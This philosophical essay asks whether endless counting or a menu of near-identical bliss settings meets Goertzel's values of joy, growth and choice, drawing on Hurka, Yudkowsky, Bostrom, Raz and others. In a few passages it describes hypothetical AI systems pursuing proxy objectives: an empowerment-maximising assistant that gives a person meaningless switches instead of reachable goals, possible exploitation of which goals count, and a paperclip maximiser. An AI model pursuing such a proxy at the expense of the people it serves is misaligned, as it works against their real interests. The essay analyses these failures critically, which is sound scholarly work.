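In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls held that a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose with full information and careful thought, so he accepted that counting grass is this man's good. The man would be surprising because of what Rawls called the Aristotelian Principle, that people usually enjoy an activity more when it draws on more complex abilities.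 But this principle is a generalisation about human psychology, so it doesn't imply that the man is mistaken.

Rawls changed only the activity. His man can still think clearly, and nobody has tampered with his desires. He resembles a mind in the enjoyed version that came to love counting without help from the machines. He does his own counting and finds out something new, since nobody else knows how many blades are on the lawn.

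In *The Meaning of Life*, Richard Taylor (1967) kept the activity fixed and varied the desire. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor argues that this existence is meaningless because nothing ever comes of it, not because the labour is hard. It would be just as meaningless if the stone were a pebble. He adds that giving Sisyphus a different stone each time would change nothing, and the same applies to a register that shows a different number each time.

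Taylor then imagines that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him want to roll stones. He now gets what he wants, forever. This closely resembles the enjoyed version, with the gods in place of the machines. But Taylor describes a compulsion more than a pleasure, since Sisyphus is restless again as soon as a stone reaches the top.

Peer, in Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), changes both his own activities and his desire for them. He spent 67 years studying the human brain before he took up the table legs, the group theory and the comic operas, and every pursuit engrossed him completely while it lasted. During any one vocation he is like a mind in the enjoyed version, but his life as a whole has far more variety. Yudkowsky takes the table legs as a sign that Peer has run out of better things to do. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* disagrees, because Peer's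 vocations come at random and the table legs just happened to follow some harder ones.

All three characters do something. The minds in the noticed and enjoyed versions only watch, and those in the separate version don't watch either.

### Facts that explain nothing

The next number may be trivial because it teaches nothing general. In the second of his Uehiro Lectures at Oxford, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2024) asked why knowing a fundamental scientific law is worth so much more than knowing how many blades of grass are on a lawn. He answered that the law concerns many more objects, times and places, and that a person can use it to explain many other truths. Knowledge can have one of these features without the other. Hurka mentions biologists who study a single pond north of Toronto, whose subject is narrow but whose knowledge of it is very well connected.

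He illustrates the value of explanation with a deliberately simple model. Each truth a person knows is worth one unit, plus one more for every other truth she has used it to explain. Seven unconnected facts are worth 7 units. If one of the seven explains the other six, the total rises to 13. If one explains two others, and each of those explains two more, the total is 17. The top truth is worth 7 because it indirectly explains the bottom four as well, the two middle truths are worth 3 each, and the bottom four are worth 1 each.

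The count scores too well on this model. A mind that knows the rule "add one" can use it to explain every number it sees. After n numbers, the numbers are worth n units and the rule is worth n + 1, so the total is 2n + 1. The register matches the 17-unit structure after eight seconds and would eventually exceed all of science. Extent doesn't exclude the count either, since 1,000,001 follows 1,000,000 whether the things counted are pebbles or galaxies.

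Hurka attaches no importance to the exact figures, and he deals with the problem by dividing truths into kinds. Each further truth of the same kind has either no value or a value that quickly shrinks towards zero. Explaining varied truths also counts for more than explaining similar ones, which is why Newton's single account of falling bodies and orbiting planets was such an advance. If each further number is worth half as much as the one before, and the value of explaining it also halves, the numbers and the rule together are worth less than five units however long the count continues. Seven unrelated facts of different kinds are therefore worth more.

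Whether a new thing is trivial therefore depends almost entirely on how things are divided into kinds. Hurka says this division reflects the judgement that knowing a greater variety of truths is better, rather than a non-evaluative fact about nature. Goertzel's word "improved" raised the same difficulty.

This account still does better than the formal measures on another case. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, asks whether someone who declines to spend an evening memorising the telephone book for Topeka, Kansas, has missed anything. The repeated coin tosses satisfied the measures that involve an observer, but they do badly on Hurka's account because, like the telephone book's entries, they explain nothing and are all of one kind.

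Hurka gives trivial facts a minimal value. He rejects a threshold of significance because a great many facts just below it would then be worth less than a single fact just above it. He also points out that the effort to learn trivial facts almost always keeps a person from something better. That is a good reason not to count grass, but it has less force for minds that have nothing else to do.

### Skill and effort

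Perhaps the count is trivial because it demands no skill. Hurka values achievement much as he values knowledge, except that a goal gains value from the other goals a person achieves as means to it. Complex plans can fail in more places and need more skill to carry out. Variety matters too, so Hurka thinks an assembly-line worker's activity has little worth in itself. The worker makes a huge number of movements to earn a day's pay, but they are nearly all the same.

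The blissful minds achieve nothing because they do nothing. If each mind instead added the next number itself, the sums would get longer as the numbers grew, but on Hurka's account this would be no more of an achievement than assembly-line work.

The philosopher Gwen Bradford understands difficulty in terms of effort instead of complexity. Hurka objects that a virtuoso violinist who plays a hard piece effortlessly has surely achieved something, even though on Bradford's view the performance isn't difficult for him. The count gives another reason to hesitate about effort. The machines could weaken each mind's memory until carrying a digit was a terrible struggle. If effort made the difference, the count would then become an endless series of achievements, though its result would be no more worthwhile.

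Skill is also a poor guide to what is trivial. Watching a sunset isn't trivial, though it takes no skill, and reciting the Topeka telephone book backwards would be trivial despite the great skill required.

### Learning and boredom

A third explanation is that the count doesn't develop anyone. Yudkowsky defends something close to this in *Complex Novelty*, using a Rubik's Cube as his example. A novice's first scrambled cube teaches her ideas she can use elsewhere, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest in place. The second cube may still be hard to solve, but it won't surprise her in the same way. Learning is fun, Yudkowsky writes, "but it uses up fun". A larger cube would teach her a little more.

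Yudkowsky rejects the apparent implication of this, that cleverer minds run out of fun sooner and Peer should make himself stupid enough to find every table leg a challenge. He argues that fun lies in problems between the trivial and the impossible, and that a more capable mind has many more of them. A chimpanzee, for example, can't understand the cube at all. Each insight also brings some previously impossible problems within reach. He therefore wants minds to keep becoming more intelligent, even if they must leave most of the challenges at each level unexplored.

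His worst case is a future in which the deep insights have run out and a mind has to be thrilled by learning that 845 times 109 is 92,105. That discovery is roughly at the level of the register. He doubts that it would come to this, citing the Busy Beaver problem of finding the most steps a computer program of a given size can run, among programs that eventually stop. For the smallest four sizes, *Complex Novelty* gives 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. The fifth value, 47,176,870, was then only a conjecture, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024.

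Like the register, this is a series of whole numbers that rises forever. But no single program can produce all of it, so a mind that keeps finding further values must keep having new ideas. Yudkowsky considers this suggestive but not conclusive. He also concedes that someone might not want to spend eternity on slightly larger programs, so a supply of new insights may be necessary but not sufficient for a good life.

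An account based on development has to consider a whole life. Otherwise, someone who forgot the same lesson every night and relearned it every day could count as making endless progress. The account also has to specify what must change. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes someone playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever, with the pixels in slightly different colours each time. This is still the same thing over and over. But people shouldn't get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence, even though they do both constantly.

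He suggests that people should accept repetition at the lowest levels of activity, such as breathing, and at the highest, such as reasoning, and look for novelty in between. The levels matter because almost anything looks repetitive from far enough away, as all of mathematics is proving theorems. Activities can also look repetitive up close. A chess program that could watch its own code would see the same few steps at every move. Mathematics has plenty of variety between proving theorems and writing individual symbols, while the register has almost nothing between its fixed rule and its changing digits.

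Yudkowsky thinks that not every intelligent mind would reject the count for this reason. Every agent has to explore sometimes instead of repeating what has worked so far, but it can need information without valuing novelty. He imagines an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would look for better methods as long as it expected the search to increase its total number of paperclips, then use the best one forever. It would explore without ever being bored. Boredom evolved in people partly because it made them explore, but people now want novelty even when they have nothing to gain from it.

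Other minds might also draw the line between old and new differently. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who find a new shade of pixel novel enough, and others so easily bored that they would look at one day of one human life and skip the rest. A superintelligence that understood the register perfectly might therefore see nothing wrong with it, so its designers can't count on intelligence alone to make it bored.

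### Variety and progress as goods

Another way to judge novelty is by what it adds to the value of a life rather than by what it teaches. The philosopher Franz Brentano held that the arrangement of good things can make a whole better or worse, and Roderick Chisholm developed the idea in *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986). Under *bonum variationis*, or the good of variety, combining two different goods is better than combining two similar ones, other things being equal. Someone who has just enjoyed a painting would do better to listen to music than to look at an exact copy of the painting. Under *bonum progressionis*, or the good of progress, a series that rises from a lesser good to a greater one is better than the same series in reverse.

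Variety in this sense has to be variety among good things. In the separate version the bliss never changes, and in the noticed version only the number accompanying it does. Only the enjoyed version contains goods that differ, because delight in 1,000 and delight in 1,001 have different objects. If any difference is enough, every second adds to the value of variety, but if the size of the difference matters, the count adds very little and someone has to judge how similar the two delights are.

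The count more clearly lacks the good of progress, since the numbers rise but the pleasure doesn't. If the register instead counted down from some enormous number, nobody's life would get worse, which suggests that counting up doesn't make anyone's life better.

The machines could respond by starting every mind at half the maximum pleasure, then raising it to three quarters, seven eighths and so on, without ever reaching the maximum. The future would then contain endless progress in Brentano's sense, but the increases would soon be too small to notice. The principle therefore needs a minimum step size, as Goertzel's growth does.

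### Worth caring about

The remaining explanation is that the next number isn't worth caring about, whatever anyone feels. Taylor seems to agree at first. He says the implanted desire leaves Sisyphus's existence exactly as meaningless as before, because the stones still roll back and nothing comes of the work. The work would have a point if the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple.

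But Taylor then imagines the temple finished. Sisyphus can only look at it forever, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom". Taylor decides that he dismissed the implanted desire too quickly, and that the meaning it gives may be better than any the temple could. Migratory birds would gain nothing from a comfortable cage, because they care about flying. On this view, a mind that longs for the next number and always gets it has the only kind of meaning there is.

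Taylor's argument would be stronger if Sisyphus had to choose between one temple and an eternity of rolling stones, but he could also go on to build a different temple, and then a city. That would be growth of the kind Goertzel hoped for, with lasting results and always more to do. The comparison with birds doesn't quite fit the blissful minds either, since the birds are at least flying. Taylor himself later adopted a stricter standard in *The Meaning of Life (III)*, where he holds that lives are meaningful only if they are creative. Neither a stone-roller nor a spectator of numbers could meet it.

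Someone who thinks that only some things deserve interest can reject the count and every variation on it. Susan Wolf, for example, ties meaning to love for things that are worthy of love. But this explanation doesn't say why the next number isn't worth caring about. Its defender will probably answer that the number explains nothing or leads nowhere, which returns the argument to Hurka and Yudkowsky.

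### Bostrom on interestingness

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if machines could do everything better than they could. Good enough technology could easily make people feel interested, but it is harder to say whether anything would still deserve their interest. In some of the passages on steve.blog (2024), Bostrom is pessimistic about this. He expects diminishing returns to set in quickly if all ideas have already been had, and he thinks objective interestingness will probably peak around the arrival of machine superintelligence.

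Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that Bostrom also offers some consolation. If people ran out of art to appreciate, they could change their standards of interest a little and enjoy finer distinctions. They could also turn to pleasures that don't depend on novelty. A reader might exhaust Shakespeare after a few decades, but the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one from a century earlier. Bostrom compares a life without further growth to a "living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing under fixed rules and within fixed limits.

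Bostrom's suggestion about finer distinctions is uncomfortably close to the enjoyed version, where the machines also change what minds find interesting until the available novelty is enough for them. It seems harmless to change someone slightly so that she hears more in a string quartet, but not to change her so much that she loves the next number. His suggestion alone doesn't show where to stop.

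The tea example is more persuasive, because nobody claims that the next cup is a form of growth. It shows that a repeated pleasure can keep its value, which helps a defender of joy but not someone who needs the count to be growth. The kaleidoscope does involve novelty, but it changes under a fixed rule, as the register does. The difference between them must be the "inexhaustible richness" that Bostrom finds in the kaleidoscope, and a definition of growth would have to explain that richness.

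Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a complaint that Bostrom surveys every possible answer to what keeps life interesting instead of making specific predictions. Another review, Hammerton's *Deep Utopia* (2024), criticizes Bostrom for suggesting that immense pleasure and beauty might compensate for a lack of meaning without explaining how to weigh them against meaning. Without that explanation, someone could agree that the count is completely trivial and still not know how much that matters to a mind in bliss.

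The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten doubts that even sport would stay interesting. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much they would lift, there would be little reason to watch. The next number is just as predictable, which may be part of why it's dull. But predictability can't be the whole explanation, since nobody can predict a coin toss and an endless series of them is also dull. The reviewer also complains that Bostrom includes no story set in his utopia, and isn't sure they could write one about lives that look happy and meaningful from outside. A story about the register would be much harder to write, because nothing in it would change from one page to the next.

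### In defence of counting

Some people find whole numbers interesting. The mathematician G. H. Hardy once told Srinivasa Ramanujan that his taxi had a rather dull number, 1729. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. Number theory grew out of counting, and there are still problems about prime numbers that nobody can solve. A mind that watched the register for long enough might start to notice patterns like these.

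But if it did, it would be doing number theory, and the future would no longer be the one in the counterexample. Ramanujan cared about how 1729 relates to other numbers, whereas a mind in the enjoyed version cares only that the next number has arrived. Some people wouldn't value the mathematics much either. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* can't see how solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem is better than making another table leg.

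People also value a great deal of repetition. Monks say the same prayers for decades, and a commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* mentions people who can enjoy playing Mario Kart thousands of times. The first commenter on that post asks whether Yudkowsky has described human boredom or only his own, since plenty of people seem happy to keep winning the same way year after year. Another replies that these people's lives still vary from year to year, and that they couldn't bear a world as repetitive as a video game.

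These examples show that an activity can be worthwhile without much novelty. But a monk doesn't claim that the ten-thousandth repetition of a prayer is new, and if he thinks repeating it has helped him grow, he means that he has become more patient or devout. The examples may therefore make the future in the counterexample seem less bad, but they don't show that the count is growth.

The charge of parochialism is harder to answer. Yudkowsky's easily bored aliens might find all of human art as trivial as people find the count, and it isn't clear what would make them wrong. Hurka's standard is less open to this charge than boredom is, because even a very alien mind could confirm that the rule for counting already accounts for the next number. It is less clear that such a mind should prefer truths that explain more. Hurka defends that preference partly on the grounds that understanding uses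 rational powers other animals lack, and a mind that didn't care about those powers would have no reason to accept his argument.

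## Choice when the options barely differ

Whether the daily menu of a thousand bliss settings gives the minds any choice depends on what choice requires. A café with a thousand nearly identical soups offers more options than one that serves only soup, fish and cake, but its options differ less. Options can also differ without being worth wanting, like three kinds of poison, and a customer who is half asleep can't weigh up even an excellent menu. The blissful minds certainly have many options, but it is much less clear that these options differ, that the differences are worth wanting, or that the minds can deliberate about them.

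### From three axioms to counting

Economists who study freedom of choice compare menus, which they call opportunity sets. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking them:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two menus with a single item give equal freedom, because neither gives any choice.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu of two items gives more freedom than either item alone.
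- Independence: adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change how they rank against each other.

Each axiom looks harmless, but only one ranking satisfies all three. The menu with more items always gives more freedom, whatever the items are.

To see why, compare the bliss settings with three different lives, those of a mathematician, a sailor and a monk.

1. Setting 411 alone ties with the mathematician's life alone, since neither menu gives any choice.
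2. Add setting 412 to both. By Independence they still tie, so settings 411 and 412 give as much freedom as the mathematician's life and setting 412.
3. Setting 412 alone also ties with the sailor's life alone. Add the mathematician's life to both, and setting 412 with the mathematician's life ties with the two lives. Two settings therefore tie with two lives.
4. The same reasoning with setting 413 and the monk's life shows that three settings tie with three lives.
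5. By strict monotonicity, settings 413 and 414 give more freedom than 413 alone. Add 411 and 412 to both, and four settings give more freedom than three, so they also give more than the three lives.

Every further setting adds freedom in the same way, and the full menu of a thousand beats the three lives easily.

Independence is the axiom that makes nominal options count. Someone who could only be a mathematician gains a real alternative when setting 412 becomes available, while someone who already has setting 411 gains almost nothing, yet Independence treats the two additions alike. Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". In their example, as the philosopher Martin van Hees retells it in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), they add a red car to a menu with only a train and to a menu with only a blue car. They regarded their theorem as a kind of impossibility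 result and suggested giving up Independence.

Without Independence, strict monotonicity still makes settings 411 and 412 better than 411 alone, but the improvement can be tiny, and a thousand tiny improvements need not add up to more than three lives.

### Options worth having

The economist Amartya Sen replied to Pattanaik and Xu in the same journal issue with *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, and van Hees credits him with the objection that their whole framework neglects preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (2019) includes a later example of Sen's, in which someone who can already have a certain car gains no real opportunity from the offer of a similar one with a defective gearbox. Sen adds that even an option as good as the best one already available may add no real opportunity, because the person could not do better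 than before.

That describes the bliss menu well. Every setting gives the greatest pleasure a mind can feel, so a mind that wants pleasure gains nothing from having a thousand settings instead of one.

Sen thinks the available options matter, as well as the one chosen. He compares two people who both starve, one because there is no food and the other because of a religious fast. He considers the second person better off because she could have eaten. The availability of food also changes what she is doing, since a person can fast only if she is able to eat. But taking setting 411 when 412 was available is hardly a different act from taking 411 when it was the only setting.

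But preferences create their own problem, because the machines can change them. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) surveys several ways to include preferences in a measure of freedom. The simplest is to value a menu by its best item. By that measure, if the machines have made a mind care only about pleasure, a single bliss setting gives it more freedom than the three lives do.

A better measure allows for all the preferences the chooser might turn out to have. One menu gives at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best by every one of those preferences. The bliss menu then no longer beats the three lives, since someone might prefer sailing to bliss, but it doesn't lose to them either, since someone might prefer bliss. Foster notes that if every logically possible preference is equally likely, one version of this measure reduces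 to counting options again, since even setting 412 could be somebody's favourite. Restricting the measure to reasonable preferences would prevent this, but someone would have to judge that preferring setting 412 is unreasonable.

Sen also distinguishes the range of options from the process that produced it. Foster illustrates this with Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Her society had removed most other occupations from her options, including civil engineering, which she preferred. He also considers a Jill whose neighbours press her to adopt a local chieftain's preferences. The machines do something like both, since they have removed every ordinary life from the options and, in the enjoyed version, have also changed what the minds want.

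Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake, though it often helps people get better outcomes. If he is right, choice does not belong among Goertzel's basic values. His reason is that several plausible conditions on the value of choice contradict each other. Suppose that any rational person must prefer bliss to both the mathematician's life and the sailor's, but may prefer either of those two to the other.

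1. Start with bliss alone and add the two lives. The value of the freedom doesn't increase, because nobody could rationally prefer the additions.
2. The menu of all three is at least as good in this respect as the two lives without bliss, because extra options do no harm.
3. The two lives are better in this respect than the mathematician's life alone, because a rational person might want either.
4. Bliss alone must therefore give more valuable freedom of choice than the mathematician's life alone. But neither gives any choice.

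At least one of these claims must be given up, and Goertzel would probably reject the condition behind the first step. In 2004 he wanted beings to be free to choose even unhappiness, so he presumably saw some value in being able to choose badly. But without that condition, the car with the defective gearbox may count as a gain in freedom after all.

### How different the options are

Other economists left preferences out and tried to measure variety directly. According to van Hees, one proposal measures it by the greatest distance between any two items. This has the strange result that a country permitting only the far left and the far right to speak would have as much freedom of speech as one that also permits everyone in between.

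Under this measure, 998 of the settings on the bliss menu are redundant, which seems about right. But the remaining two may score quite highly, because even if a mind can barely tell each setting from the next, a thousand such steps could lead from a cool, calm bliss to a hot, frantic one.

Pattanaik and Xu returned to the problem in 2000 with a measure based on similarity. They divide a menu into the smallest possible number of groups whose members are all similar to each other, and count the groups. The three lives presumably form three groups. The number for the bliss settings depends on what counts as similar:

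| Settings count as similar if they are | Groups in the bliss menu |
|---|---|
| Identical | 1,000 |
| No more than one step apart | 500 |
| No more than ten steps apart | 91 |
| Both forms of maximal bliss | 1 |

Only the last of these standards ranks the menu below the three lives, and nothing in the measure favours that standard over the others. Van Hees also objects that the measure ignores how dissimilar the options are. On this measure, a choice between a blue train and a red bus gives as much freedom as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine.

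He tried to repair Independence using distances. If two menus tie and we add the same item to both, the menu further from that item should come out ahead. If one menu is already ahead, it should stay ahead unless the new item is closer to it than to the other menu. He first measured the distance from an item to a menu as the distance to the nearest item on that menu. With this measure, four equally spaced bliss settings are enough to produce a contradiction.

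The ranking of the menus {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} depends on the order in which their settings are added. Settings 1 and 4 tie when each is alone. Adding setting 3 to both puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}, because 3 is further from 1 than from 4. Adding setting 2 keeps that order, because 2 is one step from the nearest setting on each menu, so {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}. But if setting 2 is added first, {2, 4} beats {1, 2}, and adding setting 3 then makes {2, 3, 4} beat {1, 2, 3}.

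Van Hees proves similar results for other ways of measuring the distance, and mentions two theories of diversity that avoid the problem by starting from different assumptions. His result therefore doesn't show that diversity can't be measured. A defender of the three values also doesn't need a complete ranking to say that three lives differ more than a thousand shades of bliss do. Some philosophers, including Ian Carter, would still reject this approach because they deny that the variety of a person's options affects how free she is.

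### Ten bits of control

Computer scientists have a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives, which sounds closer to what Goertzel wanted. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* while looking for a goal that would suit any creature or robot, whatever its body and surroundings. They took one hint from the board game Othello, whose players improved greatly once they realised that it helps to have many moves available. Since some moves lead to the same result, the researchers measured the effects of actions instead of counting the actions available.

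Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the message sent and its later sensor readings are the message received. For a sequence of actions A and a later reading S, empowerment is

max I(A; S)

where I(A; S) is the number of bits the reading reveals about the actions, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. If the actions reliably lead to N distinguishable readings, empowerment is log2 N bits.

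A thousand distinguishable bliss settings therefore give about 10 bits, and a choice among three lives gives about 1.6. A thousand settings that all feel the same give zero bits, because actions with the same effect count as one. The register also adds zero bits, because no mind can change its number.

Empowerment discounts exact duplicates but still counts trivial differences. Blurring the mind's perception doesn't help much. If it could reliably distinguish only settings ten steps apart, a hundred would remain, which still gives 6.6 bits. The menu scores below the three lives only if the mind can distinguish no more than two settings.

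A defender could object that 1.6 bits understates the three lives, because each leads to further choices. The original definition uses only the sensor reading after the last action. If each day's bliss replaces the previous one, a mind's state after a year depends only on its latest pick, so the menu never gives more than 10 bits, or 1,024 outcomes. The three lives exceed that after nine more two-way choices with lasting effects, since 3 × 2^9 is 1,536. However, Klyubin and colleagues also allow the reading to include the agent's memory. A mind that remembers all its past settings gains another 10 bits every day.

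The result also depends on what the sensor registers, so whoever selects the sensor has to decide which differences matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor to select the features of the future that the agent seeks to control. A sensor for pleasure would give the bliss menu zero bits, because every setting gives maximum pleasure, while a sensor for warmth would give it 10 bits.

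Klyubin and colleagues didn't claim that empowerment measures what is worth doing. They mention a creature that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash and see it. Maximising empowerment would preserve its eyes and the flash, even if the flash is useless to it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not actual reward.

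Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an AI assistant can serve a person very badly by maximising her empowerment. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. The assistant can give her a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. She can flip one switch or none at each move, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 possible histories, or 9 bits. The assistant can instead let her reach any one of the four goals at any of the three moves, or none. That makes only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximises her empowerment gives her the switches.

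The switchboard is almost the same as the bliss menu. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure of how likely a person would be to attain each goal she might have, if she tried. The switchboard gets the lowest possible score on this measure. The bliss menu would too, if the possible goals were things like raising a child or proving a theorem. But if the goals were "have setting 1", "have setting 2" and so on, all of them would be attainable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a companion paper examines how an AI with such an objective could exploit the choice of goals. Machines that can rewrite what minds want are well placed to do that.

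### The man in the pit

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that trivial options aren't enough to make a person autonomous. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he holds that an autonomous person is part-author of her own life, which requires certain mental abilities, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options.

Raz uses two characters to explain what makes a person's options adequate. The man in the pit can decide when to move about, when to sleep and when to get up, but none of these decisions matters for long. The hounded woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her. Her decisions are far from trivial, but she has to spend all her thought and energy on staying alive. Raz concludes that options must be varied and include some that are not trivial.

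A mind in the counterexample is like the man in the pit, though far more comfortable. It can choose how warm its bliss will be today, but the choice will make no difference by tomorrow. It may also resemble the hounded woman, if ecstasy takes up all its attention as the animal takes up hers. It would then lack the mental abilities that choice requires as well as the options, since it couldn't think about an alternative even if the machines offered one.

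The comparison with the man in the pit is weaker because the blissful minds are comfortable. Most people would pity the man because he is presumably bored, lonely and cold, and they could easily mistake some of that pity for a judgement about his options. Someone who feels that the blissful minds still lack something, even without these troubles, has better evidence that having such poor options matters in itself, but others may find that the feeling disappears along with the discomfort.

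Raz also thinks that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of what is good, so bad options add nothing to it. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* objects that both claims are too strong. Goertzel would have to agree, because he wants to protect beings who prefer unhappiness. But one can reject both claims and still keep the adequacy condition, because the problem with the bliss settings is that they barely differ, not that they are bad.

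A more serious difficulty is who decides which choices are trivial. A wine taster cares about differences that other people can't detect, and a mind that has known only bliss for a million years might care passionately about a slight change in warmth. Raz can reply that a choice is trivial if it leaves the rest of the chooser's life unchanged, however strongly the chooser feels about it. That test doesn't depend on human tastes, and the choices on the menu are trivial by it. Still, Raz's adequate range of options is a minimum, whereas Goertzel wanted a quantity to maximise. Raz's cases show that the blissful minds fall below the minimum, but they don't provide a way to compare two futures that both meet it.

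### Picking without a reason

A mind in unvarying bliss has very little reason to prefer one setting to another. All the settings are equally pleasant, it can't tire of any of them because the machines have switched off habituation, and nothing later depends on its decision. Even if it likes warmth, a warmer setting can't be more enjoyable, because the cooler ones are already at the maximum.

Philosophers sometimes distinguish picking from choosing. A shopper faced with several identical cartons of milk has nothing to deliberate about, so she just picks one. She would lose nothing by flipping a coin or letting someone else take a carton for her. The minds would likewise lose nothing if the machines set each one's bliss at random every morning.

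People who choose between whole lives are in a different position from the mind that takes setting 412. Someone deciding whether to become a mathematician or a sailor may find no reason that settles the matter, but she has reasons on both sides. In Gustafsson's account of Raz, two options can have different kinds of value, so a rational person might trade them off either way. If she becomes a sailor, she has put adventure before understanding, whereas the mind has not put one value before another.

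Ruiz-Serra and colleagues express this contrast mathematically. They measure how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If she would act the same way whatever her goal was, the observer learns nothing. A blissful mind's choices would also reveal nothing about what it cared about, even though its menu gives it 10 bits of empowerment.

Goertzel's wording supports both sides. In *Joy, Growth and Choice* he writes that individuals who decide have "their own intentionality", and random picks from a menu show hardly any intentionality. But the same passage connects choices with "entropy-reducing dynamics", and picking one of a thousand equally likely settings removes more entropy than choosing one of three lives. An AI that measured choice by entropy would therefore prefer the menu.

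The 2004 definition, in which beings choose their own destiny, is less ambiguous, and choosing from the menu does not meet it. The critic therefore needs the revised example to support the third premise. In that example, each mind chose permanent bliss beforehand and gave up its later choices. This was a choice of destiny, with serious reasons for and against it.

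## Freely choosing permanent bliss

Suppose the machines offer permanent stimulation to Nora, who likes her job, could take up several others, and has an accurate description of what the machines would do to her. She thinks about it for a year and accepts. Unlike picking setting 412, this decision settles the rest of her life, and it is the last important one she will make. Valuing choice might require allowing her decision because she chose it, or forbidding it because it ends her choosing. If it required both, it would be contradictory.

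### Respecting choice and promoting it

Respecting choice means leaving people alone when they decide about their own lives, while promoting it, the consequentialist attitude, means trying to bring about as much of it as possible. Pettit explains in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited* that consequentialists hold that an option is right because it promotes value overall, and that they allow for values other than happiness.

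Promoting choice and respecting it can require opposite actions. If a speaker is about to talk two people into permanent bliss, and only prison will stop him, someone who promotes choice has a reason to lock him up, because one person then loses his choices and two keep theirs. Someone who respects choice lets him speak, even though the world will then contain less choice.

Goertzel's 2004 essay supports both promoting choice and respecting it. Its principle is to maximise choice, which is promotion, but it also lets people choose unhappiness or stagnation, which sounds like respect. Goertzel writes that human choices will be "respected and figured into the equation", but this doesn't settle the matter, because one can figure a choice into an equation and still overrule it.

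Suppose Nora has fifty years left, with ten real options in each, such as different jobs or cities, and can enter permanent bliss at the end of year five. Not counting entry itself, she gets 500 options if she stays out and 50 if she goes in. A promoter blocks her, because this removes one option and saves 450. A respecter lets her in.

If the machines offer her a menu of a thousand bliss settings once a year after she enters, the promoter's verdict depends on what he counts.

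| What the promoter counts | Nora stays out | She enters, no menu | She enters, yearly menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every option | 500 | 50 | 45,050 |
| Only options that lead to different lives | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Possible sequences of choices | 10^50 | 10^5 | 10^140 |

If he simply counts options, eleven settings a year are enough to reverse his verdict, since over 45 years they bring Nora's total to 545. He would then also have a reason to push in people who wanted to stay out, because they too would have more options inside. He can restore his original verdict by counting only options that lead to different lives, but then he needs a measure of difference, which economists have found hard to construct. The respecter avoids this problem because his view doesn't depend on how many options Nora has.

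### Selling oneself into slavery

The best-known argument against choices like Nora's concerns slavery. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) defended people's freedom to manage their own affairs, even badly, but agreed that the law should not recognise a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill argues that others should leave a person alone out of consideration for his liberty, and that his voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is at least endurable to him. But someone who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in one act, which defeats the purpose of leaving him alone. His staying doesn't show that he is content, because he can't leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free".

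The argument is strongest if we leave people alone to preserve their liberty over a lifetime. *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* (Sneddon, 2001) discusses a general rule that the philosopher Gerald Dworkin drew from the argument. Dworkin thought that paternalism, or interfering with someone for their own good, is justified only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for that person. He applied the rule to seat belts and motorcycle helmets. It would also justify keeping Nora out of permanent bliss, unless the bliss menu counts as a wide range of freedom.

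Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, denies that giving up one's freedom is paradoxical. He distinguishes a person's freedom, which depends on how many fruitful options are open to her, from her sovereignty, her right to decide about her own life. She can use her sovereignty to give up some of her freedom, just as she can use it to give away her money. In his analogy with states, if Canada's parliament voted unanimously to join the United States but the Soviet Union prevented this by threatening force, Canada could fairly complain that its sovereignty had been violated, even though the threat had kept it independent.

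Feinberg considers a case close to Nora's, in which a person consents to manipulative treatment that permanently closes some of his options, for the sake of a good he has come to value more than freedom. If his consent is voluntary and fully informed, Feinberg thinks others must not interfere.

Nozick also accepted voluntary slavery contracts, which Philmore, in a spoof defence of slavery, calls something of a watershed in moral philosophy. Nozick invented the experience machine to argue about what is worth choosing, so he could consistently hold that people have a right to plug in but would be making a mistake if they did.

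Valuing choice need not be contradictory. Respecting choice means allowing Nora's decision, while promoting choice means forbidding or encouraging it, depending on how one counts choices. The contradiction comes from demanding both at once, as Goertzel seems to.

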